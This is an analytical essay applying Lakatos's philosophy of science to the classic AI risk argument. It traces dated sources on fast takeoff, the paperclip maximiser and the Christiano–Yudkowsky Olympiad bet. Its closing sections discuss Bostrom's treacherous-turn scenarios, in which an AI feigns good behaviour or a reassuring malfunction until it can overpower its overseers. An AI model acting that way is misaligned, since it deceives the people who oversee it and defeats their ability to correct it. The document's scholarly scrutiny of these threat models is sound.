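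None of these people described their work as a Lakatosian programme. The historian of economics E. Roy Weintraub did so in 1979 and again in 1985, and called it the neo-Walrasian research programme. Weintraub (1988), in *The neo-Walrasian program is empirically progressive*, describes the existence proofs as an example of the "hardening" of its core. On this account the core took about eighty years to harden, and then waited another quarter of a century for somebody to write it down. Weiss (2002), in *The Best Way to do Economics*, a student paper that Weintraub supervised, lists its six propositions:

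1. There are economic agents.
2. Agents have preferences over outcomes.
3. Agents independently optimise, subject to constraints.
4. Agents make their choices in interrelated markets.
5. Agents have full relevant knowledge.
6. Observable economic outcomes are coordinated, so economists must discuss them with reference to equilibrium.

Whether the fifth proposition belongs on the list affects how we judge George Akerlof's famous 1970 model of the used-car market, in which sellers know more than buyers and good cars disappear from sale as a result. Akerlof had left the programme if full knowledge is in its core, but had made one of its best repairs if full knowledge is in the belt. The word "relevant" could perhaps be read to support either answer. Ostapiuk (2026), in *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*, gives a shorter core for neoclassical economics more broadly: instrumental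 rationality, utility maximisation and equilibrium, with no mention of knowledge. He also reports the objection, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Hausman among others, that nobody can find a hard core in economics that everyone would recognise.

Hindsight may also have made the programme look more unified than it was. *Arrow and Debreu Dehomogenized*, a 2012 history of their work, treats them as distinct thinkers, although economists often name a single model after both.

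Weintraub's critics mainly complained that the theory had so little empirical content that it faced hardly any contrary evidence. Salanti (1991) pressed this point in *Roy Weintraub's Studies in Appraisal*. Few critics accused Weintraub of moving a premise to escape such evidence. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg accepted that Weintraub had reconstructed the core, but thought the real issues were about the theories in the belt. Weintraub answered that the core guides applied work, and that people should judge the programme by whether that work makes empirical progress.

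This is a reasonable answer only if the applied work needs the core. Suppose an economist correctly predicts that drivers will buy less fuel after a tax. The prediction assumes that drivers respond to prices, and perhaps that they optimise, but it could be right even if nothing ties all the markets in an economy together. Its success would support the third proposition but do little to support the sixth. The same problem arises when someone credits a whole argument about AI with a successful prediction that needed only one of its premises.

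Lakatos's scheme went out of fashion among philosophers of economics after a 1989 conference on Capri, which led to a mostly critical book. Weiss quotes the economist Wade Hands as saying that the scheme fails as a strict test for good science but may still suit more modest historical work. Weintraub's six propositions are useful for such work, although they don't settle whether the programme succeeded.

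### What realists had been committed to

Realism in international relations is the view that states compete for power and security because no authority stands above them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that this competition tends to produce balances of power. Later realists looked more closely at how states choose allies. Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states balance against threats, which depend on geography, offensive capability and perceived intentions as well as power. Randall Schweller added in 1994 that dissatisfied states often join the stronger side in the hope of gain.

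The political scientist John Vasquez called realism a degenerating research programme in the *American Political Science Review* in 1997. He argued that realists had responded to evidence against balancing by inventing new versions of realism, and had never said which version was the true one, whose refutation would count against the whole approach. On his reading, a state that balanced against power confirmed Waltz's version, one that balanced against a weaker but more threatening neighbour confirmed Walt's, and one that joined the stronger side confirmed Schweller's.

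The replies appeared in the same journal that December. Waltz complained that Vasquez had distorted Lakatos and put all realists into one paradigm although their assumptions differed. He held that the older realists, who traced conflict to human nature, did not share a core with his own theory about the structure of the international system. Walt defended realism as a broad family of competing theories and said that philosophers had largely moved on from Lakatos. In his subtitle, Schweller described the newer research as refining Waltz's proposition, not refuting it.

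These defences fit together poorly. If realism is a family of rival theories, Schweller's successes are not automatically successes for Waltz, but if the newer work refines Waltz, it shares his commitments and should share his failures. In 1999 two other political scientists, Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik, made their own list of realism's core commitments, which included conflicting state goals and the primacy of material power. They said that many recent realists had quietly abandoned this core. Several of the realists they criticised replied in an exchange whose title included the question of whether anybody had ever been a realist.

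Walt's change did explain why the American alliance in the Cold War was so much stronger than the Soviet one, when a simple rule of balancing against power would have led more states to join the weaker side. But the strength of that alliance was already well known by 1987, so Walt was in the position of Tycho's followers with the phases of Venus. Waltz's own theory fared worse after the Soviet Union collapsed and other states did not promptly combine against the United States. In 2000 he wrote that a new balance would form one day but that the theory could not predict when, a claim that no number of years without a balance could contradict.

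### A verdict of degeneration that did not last

Critics who judge a programme can also be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applied Lakatos's method to the dispute over IQ. Hereditarians held that differences in test scores came mainly from genes, while environmentalists pointed to upbringing and circumstances. Urbach worked out a hard core for each side and concluded that the hereditarian programme was progressive and the environmentalist one degenerating, because he thought environmentalists kept inventing new factors to explain away unexpected results.

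Thirteen years later James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, published IQ test results from fourteen countries. Average scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in a single generation. Genes could not have changed enough in that time to explain the rise, so something in the environment must have had a very large effect on scores. Hereditarians had relied on the argument that no plausible difference in environment could be large enough to explain the gaps between groups. The vague, unidentified environmental factors that had looked like excuses in 1974 now seemed much more credible.

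Flynn did not prove Urbach wrong about everything. Environmentalists had not predicted the rise either, so by Lakatos's rules they earned little credit for it. Flynn also doubted that the tests measured intelligence directly, which was awkward for both sides. But anyone who had dismissed environmentalism in 1974 because it was degenerating would have regretted it. This counts against treating a run of bad repairs in the AI risk case as proof that its conclusion is false.

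### Why some late cores were easier to accept

How late a core was named does not distinguish the accepted cases from the contested ones. Lakatos described Prout's core about 150 years after 1815, and few people objected. Realists were arguing about the core of realism within twenty years of Waltz's book.

Who names the core can't entirely explain the difference. Realists had reputations at stake and Lakatos had none in chemistry, but Urbach was also an outsider, and his verdict did not hold up despite his neat reconstruction of the two sides.

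Whether the surviving claim could be tested seems to have mattered much more. Separated isotopes could have had fractional weights, and the inverse-square law could still have given the wrong period for the Moon after Clairaut had included every term. In both cases people could test the surviving claim without first agreeing on what had been essential to it. An undated prediction that states will balance can't be tested this way, so people have little to argue about except the definition of realism.

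A definite original text also helped. Clairaut read both his proposal and his retraction to the Academy on known dates, so it was clear what he had proposed and that he had given it up. Realism was spread across many books by many authors, and each side could pick the passages that suited its list. The AI risk case is closer to realism in this respect, because its proponents wrote a great deal over many years for different audiences.

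These precedents are biased toward successes, though. People remember Prout because physicists later found isotopes, and have forgotten most of the hypotheses that were defended in the same way and led nowhere. The scientists involved could also wait for an answer. Clairaut found his mistake about six months after sending his treatise to colleagues abroad, and chemists waited about half a century after Stas's measurements for an explanation of chlorine. A judge who can't wait that long for a theory's predictions to be tested has to start with the documents and find out what proponents said about the premise before the evidence turned against it.

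## How to establish who said a premise was inessential, and when

Before looking up any dates, a judge has to decide whether the hard core in dispute belongs to one author, an organisation or a whole field. A charge of ad hoc rescue holds only if the same party first relied on the premise and later called it inessential. A critic who quotes Yudkowsky from 2008 against a researcher who joined the field in 2018 has shown only that the two disagree.

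### Whose core, and in which words

The explanations that Richard Ngo offered in 2019 are useful here because they concern different parties. In the discussion under his post, Ngo listed four changes that he thought the previous decade had brought. Researchers worried more about how to get an intended goal into an AI at all, and more about the safety of systems built with existing methods. They talked less about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps making itself smarter, and some had criticised coherence arguments. His possible explanations were:

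- New people entered the field because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and worked out their own. The original proponents never changed their minds.
- Some of the original proponents changed their minds significantly.
- Readers misinterpreted the original proponents, or only the emphasis has changed.

If newcomers are responsible, a field can seem to have moved a premise out of its core even though nobody in it has revised their argument to save it from contrary evidence. The only way to find out is to trace what named individuals said from one decade to the next. People who changed their minds can say so. Misreading is the explanation that old texts can confirm or refute. Ngo said he would be rather surprised if any one of these explanations accounted for all four changes, so a judge should expect different explanations for different premises.

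Another participant objected that any field would contain some changes of mind, however important its subject. Ngo replied that he had found more changes than he expected, and that this might lower his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". This is a small update, and it came from a surprise that someone who already knew the history would not have had.

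Another commenter described a case that doesn't fit Ngo's list well. Early on, people found it hard to see how anyone could build a superintelligence piece by piece, so the argument needed an AI that would do most of the work itself through recursive self-improvement. Successes in narrow AI then made it easier to believe that people could build all the components directly. The commenter called this mostly a shift in emphasis, but on this account the argument did need the premise at first, and later evidence removed the need. A judge should therefore record whether a proponent says the premise was unnecessary when the argument was first made or is unnecessary now.

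The exact wording matters for both the premise and the later statement that it was inessential. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence "may be very rapid, perhaps a matter of days rather than years". Years of gradual progress would contradict "will be very rapid", but not "may be very rapid". Suppose three proponents later write "takeoff could be slow", "I never said fast takeoff was certain" and "humanity would probably lose control even in a slow takeoff". Only the third has said that the fast-takeoff premise is inessential.

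### Three dates and a search in both directions

Ranges are safer than single dates for first use ($t_1$), anomaly ($t_2$) and first declaration ($t_3$). The oldest known text gives only the latest possible date for $t_1$ and $t_3$. Overlooking an early use rarely changes the verdict, but overlooking an early disclaimer makes an old position look like a new excuse, so gaps in the search tend to count against the proponent. A critic who spends a week collecting passages that rely on fast takeoff, and an afternoon looking for passages that disown it, will probably conclude that there was a rescue, even if there wasn't.

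How much an empty search proves depends on how good it was. Let $p$ be the probability, before searching, that an early disclaimer exists, and $q$ the probability that the search would find it if it did. Then

$$P(\text{it exists} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.6, there is still a 29 per cent chance that a disclaimer exists after a search finds none. A better search, with $q$ at 0.9, reduces this to 9 per cent. $q$ may be close to 1 for a single book with an index, but it is probably much lower for an author who has written on mailing lists, blogs and social media for twenty-five years.

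A critic can raise $q$ by emailing the proponent to ask for their best early citation, and by searching for ideas as well as keywords. In a 2003 argument on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, for example, Yudkowsky described an AI that deceives its programmer and, a year later, has turned the solar system into computing hardware. He added that he thought it would take much less time, and had written "a year" only because his opponent, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, disagreed with him about speed. A search for "takeoff" would miss this message. It is a weak disclaimer, since a year is still fast, but it shows Yudkowsky making the argument with an assumption about speed that he rejected.

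Dating the anomaly takes judgement, because evidence of gradual progress accumulates with no single date of arrival. A judge can pick the earliest and latest defensible dates and check whether the verdict is the same for both. If the declaration falls between them, nobody knows whether it came before or after the anomaly. Critics have a reason to prefer an early $t_2$, because it makes more declarations count as late, and proponents have a reason to prefer a later date.

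### What each kind of source can prove

Papers and books are the best evidence of what an author was willing to defend in public, but their publication dates can be months or years after the writing. Their text can also change once it is online. The copy of Bostrom's 2003 paper on his website is labeled "slightly revised". It has "preserves" where the PhilPapers copy has "perseveres memory and personality", and some of the web addresses differ. The sentences about AI risk are the same in both, but a reader can't know that without comparing the copies.

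Archived snapshots can narrow down when a text became public. The Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, has a copy of Bostrom's homepage from 29 July 2003 without the paper and one from 5 August with it, so he very probably put it online that week. A snapshot that contains a text proves it was public by that date, but a snapshot without it is much weaker evidence that it was not yet public, because the author may have posted it somewhere else.

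A forum post shows the date it was first posted, but the author may have edited the text since. Ngo's post is an example. He first wrote that when people keep their conclusions and change their reasons, it is "a warning sign for motivated cognition". An early participant in the field objected that this was unfair to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because many of the other arguments had appeared in early discussions, although people might not have written them up clearly. Ngo apologised and said he would rewrite the passage, but the objection still quotes his original sentence. Replies are often the easiest way to recover a post's earlier wording, though edit histories are better where a site publishes them.

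Mailing lists are good evidence for dates and wording because nobody can edit an email after sending it, but saved copies may be incomplete. On 29 May, Yudkowsky (2003) sent a message to SL4, a list he had founded for discussing advanced AI and related topics. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard saved a copy that leaves out passages and marks the gaps with dots. Hibbard's reply the next day quotes one of the missing passages, which matters for the history of the paperclip maximiser. A message to a mailing list shows only what the subscribers could have known, which may be far more than the public knew.

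Memory is the weakest source for wording and dates, but it can help a judge decide where to look. The participant who objected to Ngo's sentence was recalling events from long before, and supported the memory by naming old proposals by Yudkowsky that anyone could look up. Memories of what an author privately intended are harder to use because archives don't record private intentions.

### Four kinds of declaration

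Once the search is done, a judge can sort what it found.

| Declaration | What the search found | Effect on the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Early and prominent | A disclaimer from before the anomaly, in a text that most people who know the argument have read | Refutes it |
| Early but obscure | A disclaimer from before the anomaly, in a place that few people read | Clears the proponent of inventing the point later, but people whom the prominent version persuaded may still have relied on the premise |
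| Late with reasons | A disclaimer from after the anomaly, with an account of how the argument works without the premise or of what changed | Leaves it open until somebody checks the reasons |
| Late without reasons | A bare statement from after the anomaly | Leaves it standing |

It can be hard to tell whether a disclaimer came early or late, even when its wording is clear. *Paperclip maximizer*, an old wiki entry on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, says the scenario is "also possible without an intelligence explosion", because the first borderline AGI might take over a heavily automated society with some fairly narrow trick. This looks like an early but obscure disclaimer of fast takeoff, but the surviving copy probably dates from 2017 or later, since it mentions a clicker game based on the idea, which is probably *Universal Paperclips*, released that year. The sentence itself may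 be older. Earlier in the entry, it says that "most importantly" the AI would undergo an intelligence explosion, so quoting either sentence alone would misrepresent what readers took from the entry.

### The paperclip maximiser, checked against 2003

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an AI that wants only paperclips and destroys humanity while making them. Most people understand it as a story about a badly chosen goal, in which somebody tells a powerful machine to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that the original was about an AI whose goal nobody chose. In his version, training goes wrong and leaves the AI with an alien utility function, and the most efficient way to satisfy this function happens to be making tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips.

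The difference matters because a story about a goal that programmers type in seems dated now that developers train AIs on data, while a story about training that goes wrong seems current. Yudkowsky's correction is therefore a misreading defence of the kind that Ngo described, and the procedure can test it.

Yudkowsky made the claim about an example that both he and Bostrom used. In December 2018 he wrote on Twitter that the original concerned a utility function that happens to be most efficiently fulfilled by "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip". In another, undated statement he called the version with a paperclip factory "a distortion of the original example". That statement mentions TensorFlow, machine-learning software that Google released in November 2015, so he can't have written it before then.

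The earliest known public mention of paperclip-making AIs seems to be a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He described hostile AIs with no human qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July. He imagined a superintelligence whose "sole goal is something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. He wrote that this could happen if well-meaning programmers made "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and that the machine might then turn the Earth into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Neither man mentioned paperclip-shaped molecules. The dates don't show who thought of paperclips first, because Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference.

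Any year from about 2012 is a defensible date for the anomaly. Neural networks trained on data took over most of AI research during the 2010s, and no single event made hand-written goals look unlikely.

The first declaration was made no later than December 2018. The undated statement might be up to three years older, which could put the declaration only a few years after the anomaly began, but still more than twelve years after both 2003 texts.

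Some earlier evidence for Yudkowsky's claim comes from a critic. Hibbard had proposed that AIs should value human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language with the help of human experts. Hibbard (2003), replying on SL4 under the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted Yudkowsky's answer that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI. Yudkowsky added that the training would appear to work as long as the AI could not replace people with mannequins. Hibbard thought this absurd and wrote that a truly intelligent mind would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, just as a baby's simple responses to its mother grow into a rich set of values about her.

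Yudkowsky used the idea again in a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, with smiling faces in place of mannequins. *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard's answer to that paper, quotes Yudkowsky's question whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". So both the warning about trained goals and the tiny objects were on record, without paperclips, within three months of the first paperclip message, and they reached a wider audience five years later.

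*Earlier evidence against it.* On 15 February 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) asked SL4 to consider "a mind that only wants paperclips" and told readers who wanted something else not to build "a paperclip optimization process". *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry Yudkowsky wrote with others, defines the agent's utility as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. These are ordinary paperclips. The entry may deliberately simplify to illustrate goals in general, but it would have been a natural place to mention the molecules.

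In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which he remembered describing both the loss of control over an AI's utility function and the tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. No one appears to have found it. One person asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search the archives, and Claude reported no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003 and dated the first discussion on SL4 to June 2004. But the message from February 2004 is in the SL4 archive, so the search missed at least one message, and its failure to find any from before March 2003 is weaker evidence than it looks.

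The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that the wiki entry changed along with the claim. Editors first credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and then to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. They also wrote that the "originally intended lesson" was a failure of inner alignment, in which training produces a different goal from the intended one. A later editor more accurately wrote that "Yudkowsky has since stated" that this was the lesson. The current entry, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, still contains Bostrom's phrase about manufacturing facilities, which makes little sense for molecular squiggles. Someone who read only this entry would get the wrong idea of what people wrote in 2003.

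The surviving texts indicate that Yudkowsky made his general point before neural networks became dominant, so critics can't accuse him of inventing it afterward. His claim that the paperclip story illustrated that point came later. He gave reasons for it, but it conflicts with every early text found so far. The claim is plainly wrong about Bostrom's version, which reached many readers. People who took that version to be about a badly designed goal were reading it correctly.

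Even the mannequin example supports Yudkowsky's account only in part. "Inner alignment" became a technical term in 2019, and the example fits it awkwardly. Under Hibbard's proposal, experts would have trained a standard of happiness that itself gave mannequins a high score, so the fault was at least partly in the goal people had set. Yudkowsky may have merged two of his own examples from the same spring, an ordinary mistake fifteen years later. If someone finds the message he remembers, the verdict on the paperclips will have to change.

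### Recording a core before the evidence arrives

Nobody would need to search mailing lists if proponents had published their premises beforehand. Yudkowsky did something close to this in 2016, when he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which statements in a numbered list he denied. Caplan (2016) reproduced the list and answered it point by point. It begins with the orthogonality thesis, that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and goes on to instrumental convergence. Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first statement "sufficiently jargony" that he didn't know whether he agreed. A premise that a willing critic can't understand is hard to test later, so a good list needs plain wording as well as a date.

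It also needs to show how much the conclusion depends on each item. Here is one entry as a proponent might write it, with invented numbers:

- *Date and author:* 1 March 2027, one named person.
- *Premise:* less than a year will pass between the first AI that matches a typical professional at all remote work and the first that outperforms every human research team.
- *Probability that the premise is true:* 60 per cent.
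- *Probability of catastrophe if it is true:* 50 per cent. *If it is false:* 20 per cent.
- *What would count against it:* an AI of the first kind has existed for nine months and the best human teams are still ahead in most fields.

These numbers imply an overall probability of catastrophe of $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. If the premise fails, the author is committed to 20 per cent and can't say afterwards that speed had never mattered. An author who had written 50 and 45 per cent could say that speed had mattered little, and readers could check this against the earlier numbers. This makes "inessential" a matter of degree, which is probably closer to what most proponents mean by it.

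Authors can change their minds, as long as they leave the old entry in place and date the new one. People can also cheat by publishing several lists and later citing whichever came out best, so it matters that there is only one public list. Premises also overlap. Evidence that takeoff is slow may also be evidence about how easy AIs are to correct, and separate entries won't show that connection.

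### The Olympiad odds

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried a small version of this during a long argument about takeoff. Christiano expected the performance of AI systems to grow fairly continuously and predictably, and Yudkowsky did not. They settled on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for secondary-school students. Christiano recorded the odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022.

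Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025. A copy of a prediction-market page that quotes the post shows that he also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the paper, but thought it better to commit to a rule in advance. The rule was to use problem 6, but to switch to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024 Google's systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Christiano's rule therefore selected problem 3, which the systems failed to solve.

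Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent, but to a slightly different event, namely that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He would have accepted success on past Olympiad problems that the AI had not trained on. An AI could have met that test without meeting Christiano's, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Christiano later tightened his test in a comment under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*. He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold.

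It happened. As Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reported, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Ignoring the difference in wording, Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2, \qquad \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Christiano had said in advance that a win would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been $0.92/0.84 \approx 1.1$ in Christiano's favour, which is very weak evidence. Both men had thought gold unlikely, and one commenter suggested at the time that the bet would look better if it were about something Yudkowsky thought much more likely than not.

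The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff, because the question was *when* an AI would reach a certain level. Christiano had written that gold would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. An early gold is compatible with either a steep, steady climb or a jump.

Whether there was a jump in 2025 depends on the comparison. Google's AlphaProof and a companion system had solved four of the six problems in 2024, so solving five looks like the next step. But the best publicly available model scored about 31 per cent when outsiders tested it on the 2025 problems, and the winning models' results look like a leap compared with that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributed some of the ambiguity to bad luck. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems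 could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved by then, so almost nothing in the contest could have revealed a moderate improvement.

Epoch AI was in a good position to make this complaint because it had said beforehand what different results would mean. In *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, it distinguished results that might generate hype from informative ones, and warned that the baseline was already high. Christiano and Yudkowsky would have learned more about takeoff from a question about the size of a gap, such as how many months separate the first AI that can do a typical mathematician's research from the first that outperforms the best mathematicians.

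## How to test whether a premise was needed in the original argument

To test whether an argument needed a premise, a judge can delete the premise from the first published version and check whether the conclusion still follows. Later versions may already contain repairs that hide the dependence. The date when someone disclaimed the premise can't settle the question alone, because an early disclaimer may be wrong and a late one right.

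Let $P$ be the disputed premise, $C$ the other published premises and $K$ the conclusion. If $C$ alone supports $K$ as strongly as $C$ and $P$ together, the argument didn't need $P$. If $C$ alone supports only a weaker conclusion, for instance that catastrophe is possible rather than likely, the argument partly depended on $P$. If $C$ gives $K$ no real support without a new premise $Q$, the argument needed $P$, even if its author now says otherwise.

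Deleting $P$ from the argument leaves open whether $P$ is true. After an anomaly, the judge usually has reason to think $P$ is false, and should also run the test with not-$P$ added. For example, if someone predicts a failed harvest because of drought, deleting the drought premise weakens the argument, and adding that it rained all spring weakens it further.

### Refuted lemmas in *Proofs and Refutations*

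Lakatos studied the same problem in mathematics before he wrote about research programmes. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a teacher and some pupils discussing Leonhard Euler's conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, the conjecture is that

$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces.

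The teacher gives a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat, so that $V - E + F$ should now equal 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Then remove the triangles one at a time. The proof assumes that each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, neither of which changes the total. A single triangle remains, for which $V - E + F = 3 - 3 + 1 = 1$.

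A pupil called Gamma removes a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube. Only a face disappears, so the total falls to 0 and the assumption about removals is false. The conjecture still holds for the cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a lemma (a step in the proof) without refuting the conjecture. A global counterexample refutes the conjecture.

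The teacher repairs the lemma by restricting it to triangles on the boundary. Gamma then finds an order of removal in which taking away a boundary triangle splits the network in two and changes the total again. The teacher refuses to claim he had meant only triangles whose removal leaves the network in one piece, because he thinks such "surreptitious changes in my position" would be dishonest. He openly replaces the lemma with a third version, that *some* order of removal keeps the total constant. A pupil called Kappa complains that nobody has shown how to find this order, and that the new lemma doesn't even look plausible.

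Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, says that the new premise in a repair must escape the counterexample and must apparently do "as much to establish the conjecture" as the old one did. A proponent of the AI risk case may replace fast takeoff at any time, but the new premise must meet both requirements.

Slow progress through the human range is at most a local counterexample to the AI risk case, because it counts against a lemma about speed, not the conclusion. When the teacher's proof fails in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, he can still check his conjecture by counting the corners, edges and faces of a cube, so the conjecture keeps the support it had before anyone tried to prove it. But nobody can check the conclusion about superintelligence against known cases, so it has only the support that the remaining arguments give it.

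### Saving a claim by redefinition

Another pupil, Delta, protects Euler's conjecture by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives a total of 4, so Delta answers that a polyhedron is a surface and that this is two surfaces. Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) joined along an edge give 3, so Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. An exasperated pupil then suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which the formula gives 2, which, according to Lakatos, a nineteenth-century mathematician had seriously proposed. When a picture frame gives 0, Delta adds a condition that rules out the tunnel through its middle.

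The teacher calls the method monster-barring. The trouble is that it always works, so the conjecture becomes a convention that nobody could refute.

Proponents of the AI risk case can also protect a claim by redefining its terms. Suppose a proponent holds that people could not correct a superintelligent AI, and answers every example of a correctable system by saying that it isn't really superintelligent. The claim is then true by definition and no longer gives a reason to worry about any system that somebody might build. The same can happen with "takeoff". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) dates the start of a takeoff from the point where a machine roughly matches a representative adult with access to the information and technology of a developed country, and fixes this standard at its 2014 level. A proponent who concludes from that standard that takeoff has not started is using a published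 definition, but raising the standard whenever an AI meets it would be monster-barring.

A definition added late can be legitimate. Lakatos's teacher remarks that people often define a term only when a counterexample shows them that they disagree about what it means. A judge can ask whether the new definition has some purpose besides excluding the counterexample, and whether the claim still rules anything out.

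### The conclusion of *Superintelligence*

The test also needs a fixed conclusion, and readers of Bostrom's book have stated it in different ways. In his eighth chapter, Bostrom asks whether existential catastrophe is the default outcome of an intelligence explosion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, gives the thesis that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of such an explosion, and calls the explosion a serious possibility. Adamczewski summarised the conclusion as saying that existential catastrophe is likely.

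The first two versions are conditional on an explosion, so slow progress can't refute them. Mathematicians can protect Euler's formula in the same way by restricting it to polyhedra without holes, so that a picture frame is no longer a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the conjecture loses content under this method. Likewise, a conclusion conditional on an explosion gives no reason to expect catastrophe without one. Anyone who wants to know how worried to be about the actual future needs to test the unconditional version.

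### Taking the jump out

Adamczewski thought that Bostrom's argument relied on a discontinuous jump in one system's capabilities to support three claims: that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people cannot solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. A treacherous turn is Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well while it is weak and attacking once it is strong enough to win.

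Adamczewski contrasted a sudden jump with gradual progress, while Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. Bostrom's fast takeoffs last minutes, hours or days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. The test is therefore worth running twice, first without the jump, then without the short takeoff as well.

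Bostrom gives an example of how a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a takeoff that lasts a year. A project needs nine months to get from the human level to the "crossover", where the AI itself starts to do most of the work of improving it, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If the leading project starts six months ahead, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and Bostrom thought this would be enough for the leader to shut the rival down.

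We can see how much speed this needs by stretching the example. Let the takeoff last $T$ months, three quarters of it before the crossover, and let the leader be $L$ months ahead. The leader finishes before its rival reaches the crossover if

$$T < L + \tfrac{3}{4}T, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad T < 4L.$$

Bostrom listed six technology races between the superpowers, with gaps ranging from about one month (putting a person in space) to about 60 months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads). A one-month lead would be decisive only in a takeoff shorter than four months, but a 60-month lead would be decisive even in one lasting almost twenty years. So this step requires a takeoff that is short compared with the leader's head start, but not a jump. Bostrom expected that in a slow takeoff, several projects would advance in parallel.

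His simple model of an intelligence explosion has no jump either. He supposes that outside effort $c$ doubles an AI's capability $I$ every 18 months until the crossover, where $I = c$, and that the AI's own effort then adds to it:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I.$$

Solving this gives the time in months from the crossover to any later level of capability:

$$t = 18 \log_2 \frac{2I}{c + I}.$$

After the crossover, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18. Before it, an observer sees only steady doubling, so years of predictable progress fit this model well and cannot count against the feedback loop that drives it. *The Problem*, a recent statement from MIRI, still describes that loop. The model assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, and Bostrom said he offered it only as an illustration.

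Bostrom came close to running this test himself on the claim that trial and error will fail. He wrote that people could try different approaches in sequence during a slow takeoff but would have little time to do so in a moderate one. Taking out the jump therefore changes little if the takeoff still lasts only months or a few years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument from the pace of change alone, which it expects to leave no time for "slow trial and error". But if the takeoff lasts decades, the published reason for expecting trial and error to fail no longer applies.

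Bostrom also had an argument that doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. He wrote in his preface that humanity will probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anybody from replacing it or changing its preferences. But this applies only once the superintelligence exists. In a slow takeoff, people would first have decades of experience with weaker systems, and the question would be whether they could trust what they had learned from them.

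**The treacherous turn.** Bostrom distrusts that experience because a weak AI with bad goals might act like one with good goals. It might cooperate until it could win, or even let its programmers shut it down after a reassuring malfunction so that they would trust a successor with similar goals more. It might also have no plan at all, since an AI that wants to make its sponsor happy will do useful work until it becomes clever enough to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

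These stories don't include a rate of progress, but they depend on it indirectly, because the AI's attack succeeds only if it is far stronger than everyone who might resist. The rate of progress also affects what people would see beforehand. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), Garfinkel said that in a gradual scenario people would probably see mild versions of such problems, including deception, before extreme ones. Less skilled deceivers would come first, and people would catch some of them.

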